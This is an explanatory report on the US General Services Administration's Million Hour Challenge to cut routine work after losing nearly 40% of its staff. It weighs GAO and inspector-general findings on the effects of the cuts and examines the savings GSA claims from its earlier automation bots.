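# The US General Services Administration's plan to automate one million work hours after staff cuts

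## What did the General Services Administration announce in April 2026?

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs buildings, buys goods and services, and supplies shared technology for the rest of the US federal government. In April 2026 its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, described the Million Hour Challenge, an effort to relieve the agency's staff of one million hours of routine work, partly by using artificial intelligence (AI). The effort came after the agency had lost nearly 40% of its workforce.

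GSA's main customers are other agencies. A department that needs an office, a fleet of cars or a software licence can get it through GSA instead of negotiating alone. When GSA (2026) announced Lynch's appointment in January, it said its real estate totalled about 360 million rentable square feet and that it oversaw more than $116 billion in spending through federal contracts.

The Public Buildings Service (PBS) manages federal buildings and leases. The Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) runs purchasing for other agencies, including negotiating government-wide discounts with software companies. Technology Transformation Services (TTS) provides digital services shared by many agencies, such as Login.gov, the sign-in system that 76.7 million people used in the year to September 2025. A separate office, GSA IT, runs the agency's own systems under the chief information officer, David Shive. In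 GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*, these offices lead work on real estate, purchasing and technology, and a further strategic goal covers GSA's internal operations. The Million Hour Challenge fits under that goal because it concerns how GSA's own staff spend their working time.

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2026 began on October 1, 2025. Agencies measure staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time job for one year, so two half-time workers count as one FTE. Because an FTE is also a fixed number of hours, anyone can convert a promise to save hours into a number of jobs, and Lynch was careful to discourage that interpretation when he spoke.

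### Lynch's remarks of April 14

Lynch spoke on April 14, 2026, at the OpenText Government Summit, a software company's conference in Washington. According to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he said GSA wanted AI and other automation to handle "repetitive, manual workflows" so that employees could spend more time on customer agencies and better purchasing. "We have about 400,000 hours that are currently identified," he said, describing the agency as almost halfway to its goal.

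An hour is identified once someone finds a task that looks as if it could be shortened or eliminated, though an employee may still be doing it. Lynch's "almost halfway" counts identified hours as progress but does not specify how many of the 400,000 had been removed from employees' workloads by April. GSA applies a stricter test in its performance plan, which has an indicator for the share of internal processes that the agency has automated effectively. An automation counts as complete there only when it is in use and has replaced manual effort, so hours that had only been identified would not count.

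Lynch said the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them from low-value tasks to better ones, which would help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had". He also said that the smaller headcount had not slowed the agency down. That seems at odds with GSA Labs, another programme he described that day, because it was designed to take on work that GSA lacked the staff to do. The agency asked its senior leaders which technology and workflow problems they wanted to tackle but didn't have enough people for. It then invited early- and mid-career employees to work on those problems on top of their normal jobs, for no extra pay. More than 300 people applied, which suggests real interest among the staff, and GSA chose 30 of them to work on five problems as what Lynch called "almost our internal McKinsey consulting group".

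A Federal News Network story of April 15 brought the 40% figure to a wider audience, with a headline that mentioned both the million-hour plan and the loss of staff. Guava News' *GSA Aims to Automate 1 Million Work Hours After 40% Workforce Reduction* (2026), a short digest of that story, adds two details to Washington Technology's account. Lynch said the project could expand beyond GSA if it succeeded, and the digest describes the challenge as one for USAi, the agency's AI platform, which would automate the work of contractors as well as federal employees.

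If contractors' hours count toward the goal, a million hours is a smaller share of the total work than a comparison with GSA's payroll would suggest. The emphasis on USAi is too narrow, because GSA defines the challenge more broadly.

### What the target is

GSA published the most authoritative wording seven weeks after the speech, in its *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies released on June 3. EOA stands for "eliminate, optimize, automate", the agency's method for cutting routine work. According to the playbook, GSA aims under the challenge to "shift one million hours from low to high-value work" over FY2026 and FY2027 combined. The agency calls this a "moonshot goal".

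The window therefore runs from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2027. When Lynch spoke, about six and a half months had passed, a little over a quarter of the window, and GSA had identified 400,000 hours, or 40% of the total. By that measure, GSA was ahead of schedule in finding work to remove, but these figures don't measure how quickly it was removing that work.

Press accounts disagree about the period the goal covers. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gave fiscal years 2026 and 2027 in its report on the playbook. In August, Government Executive's *GSA’s digital roadmap looks to enhance agencies’ services, CIO says* (2026) described an effort to eliminate a million hours of employee work "during the 2027 calendar year". The calendar-year version is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts GSA's document and would mean that Lynch had reported nearly half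 the goal met more than eight months before the period began.

The playbook's goal of a million hours is a total for two years, which averages half a million a year. It can be mistaken for an annual figure because abolishing a task saves time in every later year. For its earlier savings from eliminating and simplifying work, GSA estimated how many hours a year the manual process would have taken. If GSA uses the same method here, and a change that saves 12,000 hours a year takes effect on August 1, 2027, the agency could count all 12,000 hours, although employees would have gained only about 2,000 by the end of September. The wording of the goal could refer either to time that staff have actually got back by the deadline or to changes that will save a million hours in each full year. The second target is easier to hit by the deadline, although it would save more time in the long run.

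An hour can qualify in three ways: GSA can eliminate, optimize or automate the work, though most headlines mention only automation. GSA defines eliminating as rewriting or removing policies, procedures, requirements and standards that create unnecessary work. Optimizing means simplifying and standardizing what remains, within one office or across several. Automation comes last and uses technology to replace manual work that follows fixed rules. Elimination may need no software. The playbook's examples come from GSA's finance office, which some years ago stopped producing financial reports that its customers no longer needed and dropped a second layer of financial reviews that had never found a discrepancy. Shive told Government Executive in August that the initiative uses "all the tech in the toolbox", which includes getting rid of tools, systems and processes that are no longer useful.

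This breadth makes the goal more plausible, since an agency can scrap a pointless report much faster than it can build and secure software. It also makes the goal a poor measure of what AI can do, because GSA could reach a million hours mostly by cutting unnecessary paperwork.

A "shift" to higher-value work is also hard to show. An office can estimate the time it used to spend on a report it no longer writes, but someone would have to track what the same employees did afterwards to show that the time went to higher-value work. In an agency that has just lost a large part of its staff, some of the freed hours will go to covering the duties of people who have left. Those duties may well be valuable, but to most of the remaining employees, covering them would feel like keeping up rather than moving to better work.

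### The orders behind the plan

The Million Hour Challenge borrows language from the first Trump administration's 2018 management agenda, which included a government-wide goal of moving federal employees from low-value to high-value work. GSA's playbook cites five executive orders from January and February 2025 as the challenge's current mandate. Order 14158 set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting initiative. Order 14210 told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs, order 14219 had them look for regulations to rescind, and order 14222 had them review their contracts and grants. Only order 14179 deals with AI. Judging by this list, the challenge comes mainly from the drive to shrink the government, with AI as a newer means to that end. According to the playbook, agencies have made "substantial strides in right-sizing their workforces" and must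 now deal with the workload left over. MeriTalk, using figures from the government's personnel office, reported that 434,329 federal employees had left since January 20, 2025.

The million-hour goal features prominently in speeches but is not among the targets that GSA formally reports. GSA's *FY 2026–2027 Agency Priority Goals* commit the agency to centralizing procurement, modernizing its technology and making better use of its buildings. All three goals are due on September 30, 2027, the day the Million Hour Challenge ends. Neither these goals nor the indicators in GSA's performance plan mention hours of work. The closest indicator is the share of operational processes automated effectively, which was 49% in FY2025, with targets of 60% for FY2026 and 70% for FY2027. A percentage of processes cannot substitute for a count of hours, since one process may take ten minutes a month and another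 may occupy a whole team.

For each indicator in the performance plan, GSA keeps a form that records the data source, the calculation method and an assessment of how reliable the figure is, and it checks these forms at least once a year. The million-hour goal is outside the plan, so GSA doesn't have to do this for it. The public learns about progress toward the goal mostly from officials' remarks at conferences and in interviews, and the officials have had some freedom to choose what to count. "Moonshot" may be a fair label, since it signals ambition and nobody has to file an explanation if the agency falls short.

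### Who has run it

Ed Forst, GSA's administrator, made Lynch deputy administrator effective January 20, 2026. The post also made him chief operating officer, and in his statement Forst put him in charge of the agency's automation initiatives and AI strategy. Lynch had joined GSA in January 2025 and carried out the deputy's duties from March to July that year. Before joining GSA, he was an executive at the drug company Eli Lilly and at SpaceX, then chief executive of Zedsen, a British firm that uses AI to help detect early-stage cancer. He signed the foreword to the EOA playbook as its executive sponsor and was the public voice of the Million Hour Challenge from the start.

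Under Lynch, the expansion he had floated in April began to take shape as advice to other agencies rather than a shared target. The playbook was the first step. Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026) reported in June that GSA was more than halfway to its own goal and that other agencies could use the guide to start similar efforts. In July, GSA invited employees from across the government to see what it had tested internally, according to Konkel's *GSA wants other agencies to borrow what's working on tech* (2026). The showcase was held at the Interior Department on July 30, with Lynch and Shive among the speakers. Shive told Government Executive that the playbook was partly meant to calm nerves at other agencies by showing that this kind of change "doesn't have to be a big, bad, scary thing".

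*GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader* (Konkel, 2026) reported Lynch's departure on September 30, 2026, the last day of FY2026 and therefore the midpoint of the challenge. News coverage through early December 2026 names no successor.

The services whose workload the challenge is meant to reduce got new leaders in the same months. Will (2026), in *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*, reported in August that Sam Corcos would lead TTS and help oversee FAS while remaining the Treasury Department's top technology official. In early November, Federal News Network's *GSA fills two key leadership positions* (2026) reported the arrival of Jennifer Hill as head of FAS and Mark Weiss as head of PBS. Acting commissioners had been leading both services when GSA drew up its FY2027 performance plan.

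It is hard to say how much this turnover matters. The playbook warns that projects of this kind always run into delays and need engaged executives to push them through, which is a concern for a programme whose sponsor has left and whose largest offices have new chiefs. But GSA's finance office began using the method in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and the agency kept using it through the Biden years. The same office is responsible for the automation indicator in the performance plan, so the routine work of finding and removing tasks can probably continue without a deputy administrator to promote it. The million-hour figure is more vulnerable, because GSA relied heavily on Lynch to announce it and report on its progress.

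## How did GSA lose nearly 40% of its staff, and what happened to its services?

GSA lost most of these employees during 2025. Thousands accepted offers to resign or retire early, and the agency dismissed hundreds of others. It made the cuts before working out how many people it needed. Some of the work that depends most on experienced staff, such as leasing and construction, suffered as a result.

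### Checking the 40% figure

The figure of nearly 40% comes from Federal News Network's story on Lynch's April speech and is the drop in staff from October 2024. Two official reviews describe the cuts in more detail. *Federal Real Property* (2026) is an audit of PBS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) is the yearly review for FY2026 by the GSA Office of Inspector General, the agency's independent internal auditor. Neither gives a headcount for the whole agency, but their figures for individual offices allow a rough check of that figure.

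| Part of GSA | Reported loss of staff | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS | About 45% | September 2024 to November 2025 | GAO |
| PBS's property disposal office | About 33% | Year to October 2025 | GSA Office of Inspector General |
| TTS | 67% | From January 25, 2025 | GSA Office of Inspector General |
| GSA IT | 40% | During 2025 | GSA Office of Inspector General |
| Finance office | About 30%, deferred resignations only | 2025 | GSA Office of Inspector General |
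| FAS | More than 300 contracting staff, no percentage | 2025 | GSA Office of Inspector General |

PBS, TTS and GSA IT each lost 40% or more of its staff. The agency as a whole could have lost slightly less than 40% only if the remaining offices, above all FAS, lost a smaller share. That is plausible, so the press figure looks about right, although these numbers are not enough to confirm it to within a few percentage points.

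Nearly all of the decline in PBS's staff came after December 2024. PBS had almost 5,700 employees in September and still had more than 5,600 at the end of December. So, at least for PBS, it makes little difference whether the losses are counted from October 2024 or from the change of administration in January 2025.

GSA's reported percentage loss of staff was also more than three times the overall loss across 22 major agencies. GAO found that staffing at those agencies fell by just over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*.

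### How people left

GSA employees had reasons to consider leaving before the agency offered them money to go. On February 11, Michigan Public (2025) reported that GSA planned to close all its regional and field offices and move staff to four or five hubs. Everyone had to stop working remotely by March 3. It was unclear what would happen to employees who lived far from a hub.

The Trump administration had already offered most federal workers deferred resignation. An employee who accepts agrees to quit on a later date and usually stops working well before then, but is paid until that date. GSA opened its own program in March 2025, and PBS officials told GAO that every employee could apply. That month GSA also offered early retirement and cash incentives to leave.

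Opening the offer to everyone made the cuts quick, but it let employees rather than managers decide which jobs would become vacant. GSA therefore gave up much of its control over which skills it kept. In the finance office, about 30% of the staff took deferred resignation, and many left too quickly to hand over their duties properly.

GSA also used layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force. An agency needs a formal reason for one, such as a lack of work, a shortage of funds or a reorganization, and must follow set procedures in choosing who goes. Litigation paused layoffs and reorganizations at federal agencies in May 2025, which helps explain why PBS put its new structure in place in October instead of July. Layoffs appear to account for the smaller part of the total, as TribLive reported that thousands of employees left through the resignation and retirement programmes, while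 the agency dismissed hundreds.

GSA closed some teams entirely. The best known was 18F, a group inside TTS that helped other agencies build and buy software. In March 2025 the new TTS director announced that TTS would end all work that was neither critical nor required by law and dismiss the people who did it. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, the director believed that TTS had made the most aggressive changes of any part of GSA, partly because it was small and had political leadership. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general planned to examine 18F's closure in FY2026.

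Losing 18F matters for the Million Hour Challenge because 18F's staff knew how to build digital services inside the government. GSA was dismissing people with those skills about a year before Lynch described an agency-wide drive to automate.

More staff may leave TTS. In September 2026, *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* (Will, 2026) reported on an email from Sam Corcos, the acting director, about a new reassignment initiative. Corcos wrote that it was meant to ensure that GSA could meet its mission and "evolving priorities".

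### The Public Buildings Service

PBS leaders originally wanted deeper cuts than they made. In February 2025 an official email set out a plan to eliminate 3,557 positions, about 63% of the workforce, through layoffs. GlobeSt's *After mass firings GSA looks to rehire staff* (2026) attributes the plan to GSA's intention to halve its real estate portfolio, which would then need less support.

Published figures for staff losses at GSA's Public Buildings Service (PBS) differ because they use different end dates. GlobeSt reports that PBS fell from 5,655 employees in January 2025 to 2,853 in August, a loss of 2,802 people, or just under 50%. GAO reports a 45% drop, from almost 5,700 in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. The starting counts are nearly the same, but PBS had about 250 more employees in November than in August.

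The most likely explanation is that PBS took back some of the people it had laid off. In September 2025 it rescinded 392 layoff notices. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of fired General Services Administration employees get unexpected second chance* (2025) reported that the recipients had until September 26 to decide and until October 6 to return. If all 392 had returned and nothing else had changed, PBS would have had 3,245 employees, somewhat more than GAO counted. Some probably declined, and others may have left in the meantime. The two counts may also differ in whether they include employees on paid leave.

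Many of the departures were voluntary, so GlobeSt is misleading when it attributes the whole drop to firings in March 2025. The 392 rescinded notices equal only about a seventh of the decline in staff through August. By November, GSA had still lost a net total of about 2,600 people, whose paid time came to more than five million hours a year.

The portfolio hardly shrank. GSA terminated hundreds of leases at DOGE's direction, then reversed most of the terminations after officials discovered that closing those offices would affect benefits and services for the public, according to The Jackpot's *After DOGE-era Cuts, GSA Resumes Hiring, Scrutinizes In-office Attendance for Employees*, a repost of Federal News Network's reporting. GSA ended about 30% of the 900 leases it had originally targeted.

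PBS still manages more than 7,400 leases, so the 260 or so that it ended were less than 4% of the total. Over roughly the same period, it lost 45% of its staff. If the amount of work stayed about the same, each remaining employee had around 80% more of it. In Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026), an unnamed PBS employee said that the service had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work", and that workloads had doubled for almost everyone. People who speak to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, but the lease and staffing figures support the claim that workloads rose sharply.

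### What GAO found

Congress ordered GAO's audit in a 2024 law on water projects, before the cuts began. The auditors worked from February 2025 to April 2026, so their work overlapped with the changes at PBS. They compared what PBS did between March and December 2025 with four of the 12 practices that GAO recommends for reforming an agency: setting goals, involving employees and other stakeholders, monitoring progress and planning the workforce. They broke these practices into nine questions.

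GAO rated PBS "partially aligned" on all four practices, partly because of the scoring method. If PBS did well on one question and badly on another under the same practice, GAO rated the whole practice as partially aligned, so the details are more informative than the ratings.

PBS's stated goals for its reorganization were more consistent service, less duplication, simpler operations, a more flexible workforce and national standards for its processes. As of December 2025, it had no measures to show whether it was achieving any of them. Officials said they were designing measures of things such as space use, deferred maintenance and customer satisfaction, but GAO could not see how these related to the goals.

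PBS briefed congressional subcommittees on the planned reorganization before the pause in May 2025, but did not tell tenant agencies about it until September. It also emailed its own employees and held a town hall meeting that month, after many of their colleagues had left. Its communications plan did not include a way to collect feedback. Officials later said employees could comment by email or on an internal website, but did not tell GAO what comments they had received or how they would use them.

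PBS had no systematic monitoring plan with milestones. For at least part of the year in which it lost nearly half its staff, it also paused Project Pulse, its main survey of tenant satisfaction and its best tool for finding out whether tenants had noticed the loss. It planned to restart the survey in December 2025 but added no questions about the reorganization.

PBS officials acknowledged that they had done no workforce planning before the cuts. They began to match the remaining employees with the gaps only afterwards, by moving people into vacant jobs and rescinding some layoff notices. By December 2025 they had begun to analyse which positions they needed, but still could not say how many more people they needed to fill the gaps. PBS therefore had no estimate of its workload and staffing needs on which to base the 63% target or the 45% cut.

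#### The tenants' complaints

To assess service, GAO interviewed officials at five of PBS's largest tenants: the Departments of Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Justice, and the Social Security Administration. Most of them (three or four of the five) said they had felt the effects of the staff cuts.

One agency described delays in giving up space it no longer needed. Before PBS takes back an office, its cost estimators must work out the cost of making the space marketable. PBS now had fewer estimators, so the agency waited longer for the figures and its projects took longer. The staff shortage was slowing the disposal of unneeded space, even though the reorganization accompanied a drive to shrink the government's real estate.

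Officials at another tenant no longer knew whom to contact in certain regions. Before 2025, they had known their regional contacts and met with them often. In December 2025, PBS posted a revised contact list and held a forum for its customers.

Five agencies are too few to represent more than 100 tenants, and GAO does not claim they do. It designed the interviews to ask about PBS's earlier structure because the new one was still taking shape. The officials raised staffing anyway, which suggests that it mattered to them. But GAO did not ask about delays systematically, so it is unclear how common or how long they were.

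The same tenants had many complaints about the old PBS. Officials at one agency said it sometimes felt like dealing with 11 different GSAs, because each of the 11 regions handled leases and repairs in its own way. Most tenants said they had struggled to get updates on late projects, and that PBS's data on the space they occupied were often missing or wrong.

In July 2025, GAO also brought together six former PBS commissioners, who said it had often been unclear whether the regions or the national offices had the final say. They still valued having both when the two were in balance, and tenants valued regional employees who knew the local property market. PBS has since moved its staff out of the regional chain of command and into national business lines, with "zone managers" to preserve some local knowledge. There was a reasonable case for centralizing PBS, but it didn't require the service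 to lose 45% of its staff first. GAO mainly criticizes how PBS carried out the change.

#### Recommendations and GSA's reply

GAO recommended that the PBS commissioner set performance measures for the reorganization's goals, collect and use feedback from staff and tenants, monitor progress against milestones, and carry out proper workforce planning. GSA agreed with all four recommendations. Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* reported that Administrator Ed Forst's reply also described some progress, including new agency performance goals and short employee surveys. GAO's web page for the audit lists all four recommendations as open, meaning GAO has not yet confirmed any action to resolve them.

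The Social Security Administration (SSA) wrote to GAO that the draft audit did not adequately describe SSA's problems with GSA's recent lack of transparency, and GAO changed the text.

GAO examined property sales separately. GSA's disposal office lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and GAO reported that the agency hired private brokers to lead public sales at the same time. Facilities Dive quotes GAO's finding that asset managers had to cover for departed colleagues on projects "outside their regional area of expertise". With fewer people and less money for travel, GSA also made fewer visits to check the condition of buildings before selling them, work that is hard to automate because it has to be done in person.

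### The inspector general's view of the rest of the agency

GAO's audit of the reorganization covers only PBS. The inspector general must by law list GSA's most serious management challenges each year, and the October 2025 list, which covered the whole agency, placed the reorganization first among ten. The inspector general wrote that GSA had made widespread staff cuts "before it had effective reorganization plans in place". GAO later reached much the same conclusion about PBS.

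The Public Buildings Service (PBS) cut its design and construction staff while it had more than 16,100 construction, repair and alteration projects under way. Nearly 70% of the staff on its largest projects, which need approval from Congress, faced layoffs or took deferred resignation. On one of those projects, the entire PBS team left. The contractor, with no one else to call, contacted the inspector general's auditors. PBS assigned a new contracting officer from another region, who had no access to the contract file.

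Staff shortages can make leasing more expensive. One region lost 56% of its leasing staff while its assigned workload grew by 37%, so each remaining employee had about three times as much to do. They could not carry out full lease acquisitions, which involve finding and comparing competing offers, so they extended existing leases or let agencies stay after their leases expired. The inspector general had warned in 2020 that these stopgaps are expensive, because a landlord with no competitors has little reason to lower the rent. No one has published an estimate of the extra cost since the cuts, so we don't know how much of the salary savings it offsets.

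FAS contracting staff told the inspector general that staff shortages had lengthened processing times. Some contractors waited up to five months for GSA to process a contract change, though there is no figure from before the cuts to compare that with.

FAS was also taking on more work. A March 2025 executive order put GSA in charge of common purchasing for the whole government, in categories worth $488.9 billion in FY2024. The inspector general estimated that this consolidation would require GSA to expand its buying operations to 20 times their current level. FAS proposed to make up for its lack of staff with automation and AI, which complicates Lynch's assurance that the aim was to "not replace people", even if FAS dismissed no one in order to install software.

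The cuts also weakened the offices that would have to carry out such a plan. In 2024 the inspector general had recommended better security for GSA's software "bots", programs that do repetitive computer tasks. GSA IT was short of staff, and the agency later asked for another year to finish the corrections, saying it had lost many employees, including some key ones. The finance office, which had been using the EOA method since 2019, was late with tasks for the audit of GSA's FY2025 accounts, and some of its internal controls broke down.

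The inspector general's assessment draws on GSA's personnel data, the office's own audits and conversations with staff. It shows that the cuts caused problems in several parts of the agency, but it was not designed to measure average service before and after them. For example, it warns that service at TTS could get worse but does not show that it has. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) repeated the criticism of the reorganization in March 2026, in almost the same words and without new examples.

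### What GSA saved

The best-documented saving from this period is on rent. FacilitiesNet's *DOGEs Impact Less Than Expected* cites GAO's count of 260 lease terminations, which save about $112 million a year and match DOGE's own data. For comparison, PBS collects more than $10 billion a year in rent from its tenants. The saving comes from giving up space, which GSA could have done with its old workforce, perhaps more easily.

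FAS estimated that a plan to cancel nearly 1,000 contracts that were redundant, little used or in breach of the rules would save $15.2 million a year. It multiplied the number of contracts by $15,202, its estimate of the annual cost of administering one. This average probably overstates the saving from the little-used contracts, which should take less work than busy ones. The saving is also real only if GSA spends less on staff or gives them more useful work.

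In April, Lynch cited a much larger figure, more than $1 billion, for savings from OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide software discounts. But those savings go to the agencies that buy the software, and they come from bargaining rather than from a smaller GSA. The inspector general planned to evaluate whether GSA measures them accurately.

GSA spends less on salaries because people have left, but a fair account of the savings would subtract the cost of paying people who had stopped working, hiring brokers, extending leases without competition and recruiting replacements. PBS and FAS have both resumed hiring. Robles (2026) reported the FAS hiring plan in November in *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*.

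### Did the smaller staff slow GSA down?

Lynch said on April 14, 2026 that it had not. GAO published its audit of PBS the same day.

The two accounts concern different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Lynch argued, as Washington Technology reported, that GSA had achieved a great deal in 2025. It took on its central role in purchasing, helped lead an overhaul of the government's purchasing rules, launched its AI platform and negotiated more than two dozen software deals. These are real accomplishments, and a fairly small group of senior people can drive such projects. GAO and the inspector general looked at work that thousands of employees do every day, such as renewing leases, managing repairs and changing contracts. An agency can launch new programmes quickly while its routine services get slower, especially if it moves people and attention from those services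 to the new programmes.

Lynch's claim is wrong about GSA's operations in general, though. Tenants reported delays that they attributed to missing staff, FAS employees reported longer processing times, and GSA said it needed another year to secure its bots because it had lost staff. Lynch does not appear to have offered any measurements of routine service in reply. He would have had trouble finding them for PBS because the tenant survey was paused.

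Forst told a House committee in March 2026 that GSA was not meeting the standard of a responsible landlord in its upkeep of buildings. He put much of the blame on slow approvals and a lack of funds. He has a point, since GSA's estimate of its overdue maintenance rose from $1.21 billion in FY2016 to $6.1 billion in FY2024, before the staff cuts. But by August he was telling the heads of GSA's offices that "we need to meaningfully increase our hiring in certain disciplines", according to Government Executive.

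The federal courts have asked to manage their own buildings. The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the courts, told Congress that the problems had become worse since GSA lost so many staff. It has wanted this change for decades, however, so the request alone is not evidence that the cuts did damage. In July 2026 three senators introduced a bill to let the judiciary manage courthouses in 10 districts. Forst called the bill "misguided" and cited earlier GAO reports as evidence that the courts were not ready for the job.

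There is much less evidence about the parts of GSA outside PBS. GAO's audit of the reorganization does not cover FAS, TTS, GSA IT or the finance office. The inspector general's assessment does, but it has no before-and-after figures for how long a typical purchase takes or how well digital services such as Login.gov work. That assessment dates from October 2025, and GAO's findings on PBS end in December 2025. Both predate the 2026 hiring and most of the work on the Million Hour Challenge, so they can't show how much those efforts have relieved the remaining staff.

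## What had GSA automated before 2026?

By the end of 2025, GSA had deployed more than 190 automations, which it estimated had saved over two million hours of work since 2019. The examples it has published are mostly software "bots" that follow fixed rules and use no AI. The inspector general found in 2023 that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed from its bots, so the true figure could be well below two million.

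### From bots to EOA

GSA helped lead the government-wide effort to move employees to higher-value work under the 2018 President's Management Agenda. In August 2018 the White House budget office recommended robotic process automation (RPA) as one way to do it, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). An RPA bot imitates a person at a computer by signing in to a system, copying data, filling in forms and sending emails. It follows steps that someone has set out in advance and, as GSA's *Technology in Action* (2022) explains, makes no judgments of its own.

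GSA's finance office had started work on bots that January. "We had no expertise, no automations," its chief, Gerard Badorrek, recalled in Route Fifty's *How GSA is driving RPA across government* (2020). The agency got advice from NASA, which had built the government's first bots, according to GSA's *State of Federal RPA* (2020). It also taught 20 of its finance employees to build bots, Route Fifty's *GSA bot builders add workforce capacity* (2020) reported.

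The EOA method grew out of this work. The finance office's leaders wanted the first bots running within 100 days. While looking for suitable tasks, they realised that staff could drop or shorten some of them. They then asked everyone in the office for ideas, and almost 20% of the staff replied, with nearly 200 suggestions. The playbook dates the EOA pilot to 2019, but GSA's *Organizational Transformation* (2018), a case study by the office, had already described this survey and its first savings in August 2018.

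The finance office first aimed to save 40,000 hours a year, which it equated to roughly 5% of its workforce, and had saved 13,000 by August 2018. A later version of GSA's *Organizational Transformation* gives the better-known target of 200,000 hours. By then, the office had saved 70,000. GSA gave no reason for the fivefold increase. Both versions count hours saved by the finance office's partners elsewhere in GSA, so the office may have found more work to cut there.

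According to the case study, the 70,000 hours came from eliminating unnecessary reports, requirements and meetings. Emily Murphy, then GSA's administrator, cited the same figure when discussing RPA in a 2019 interview, and said the agency had learned to see bots as part of a wider programme, ExecutiveGov reported. In April 2019, Badorrek said GSA had identified roughly 230,000 hours, according to MeriTalk. GSA had therefore saved only around 30% of the hours it had identified at about that time. Lynch's 400,000 hours in April 2026 were also "identified", and GSA could have saved a similarly small share of them by then.

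### The finance office's results

The playbook's main success story is the finance office between 2018 and 2020. The office froze hiring for 24 months and eliminated vacant jobs. It also made 45 changes to its processes and built more than 20 bots. GSA reports these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTEs) | 450 | 343 |
| Score on the federal employee survey | 66% | 88% |
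| Funding certified on time | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| Overdue invoices | 2.58% | Under 1% |

The playbook presents the hiring freeze as part of the method because the freeze gave employees another reason to look for work they could simplify or automate.

These are good results, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement EOA caused. GSA had no comparison with a similar office that went through the same freeze and reorganization without using EOA, and the two versions of the case study describe several other large changes, most of which came before EOA.

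The finance office began reorganizing in FY2015. In the first year it transferred routine work, such as billing and paying invoices, to the Department of Agriculture. This moved nearly 250 jobs, including some held by contractors, out of the office. The finance office's workforce eventually fell from 905 to 535, so outsourcing could explain up to two-thirds of the decline. The office also merged 11 regional finance operations into four zones and offered early retirement and buyouts.

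The 45 process changes date from the second year, while the case study places EOA in the third. Much of the rise in survey scores also came before EOA. The playbook's starting score of 66% matches the office's employee engagement score for FY2015. By FY2017, before GSA started building bots, that score had risen to 78%, accounting for 12 of the 22 points.

The playbook also credits the finance office with eliminating its "material weaknesses", the most serious problems that auditors report in an agency's financial controls. The office had two in FY2014 and none from FY2015 onward. Less serious deficiencies fell from 36 to three between FY2014 and FY2017.

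Even the staff numbers are hard to reconcile. The later case study gives a total of 535, too high for an office that was shrinking from 450 to 343 at the time, according to the playbook. The playbook's figures may cover only part of the office. They resemble those for the earlier reorganization of regional finance, which involved nearly 350 people and reduced staffing by 23%, helped by a hiring freeze of almost two years. If the playbook's figures are for that group, much of the 24% cut also came before EOA.

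In one of its best-documented changes, the office moved staff to even out the work of processing other agencies' payments for repairs and alterations. Before the change, the most productive region handled 2,025 transactions per employee and the least productive 869. Afterwards, the top zone handled about 1,500 and the bottom zone about 1,250. The work was spread more evenly, but employees in the busiest area handled less than before, so these figures don't show that the office as a whole did more per person. Merging 11 regions into four zones would have narrowed the gap anyway, because each zone's figure is an average across several regions.

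The case suggests that a finance office can shrink by about a quarter without its routine work getting worse, at least if it has two years to adjust. The office's staff losses in 2025 were larger and much faster, and some of its financial controls broke down.

### How one bot worked

GSA's Heartland Acquisition Center, a regional purchasing office, started using a bot called HACMAN on January 28, 2022. Branch chief Stephen Kinsella said the name plays on Pac-Man because the bot "gobbles up" waiting orders (Morgan, 2022, *HACMAN RPA reduces processing time, saves money*).

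When another agency ordered something that no existing contract covered, the order went into a queue. HACMAN took it from the queue and entered the details, which employees had previously typed in. It also searched for the lowest-priced product or service that met the request. An employee then made the purchase.

By May 20, HACMAN had processed 11,531 orders, and GSA credited it with saving 2,883 hours. GSA's *Have you heard a-BOT it?* later reported nearly 20,000 orders and almost 5,000 hours saved, about as much as two or three full-time employees work in a year. Both estimates are based on an assumed saving of 15 minutes per order.

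That assumption is plausible for data entry, but some of GSA's other claims about HACMAN are not. Morgan reported that 12 people would have needed nearly seven years to do what the bot did in four and a half months. That is more than 80 years of full-time work, while 2,883 hours is less than a year and a half. GSA also put the labour cost avoided by May at $350,758, or about $122 an hour. That is roughly $250,000 a year for one full-time job, which seems high for typing in orders.

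Kinsella also said that the bot let his office accept more orders, since the number of available workers no longer limited it. This helps customers but complicates the count of hours saved. If the office would never have processed some of those orders by hand, the 15 minutes credited for each of them did not free up any employee's time.

Other bots handled different parts of purchasing. One checked whether companies bidding for contracts were eligible. An employee emailed it a list of company identification numbers, and it looked them up in two public databases and emailed back the results. By June 2022 it had done this 6,271 times, and GSA credited it with saving half an hour each time. A larger bot, CLARA, helped close finished contracts. It reviewed each contract's finances and, if money was left over, drafted the contract change needed to release the money. A contracting officer signed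 the change, and CLARA then completed the closing paperwork. In about a year it closed 6,000 contracts and saved over 17,000 hours, by GSA's estimate.

By 2022 GSA was also using software that could read scanned documents, which ordinary bots struggle with. A new accounting standard required details from more than 8,000 leases, some over 50 pages long. GSA expected the software to spare employees over 32,000 hours of reading. But this was a new task, so the software mainly prevented extra work and did little to reduce employees' existing work.

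### What GSA expected and what it reported

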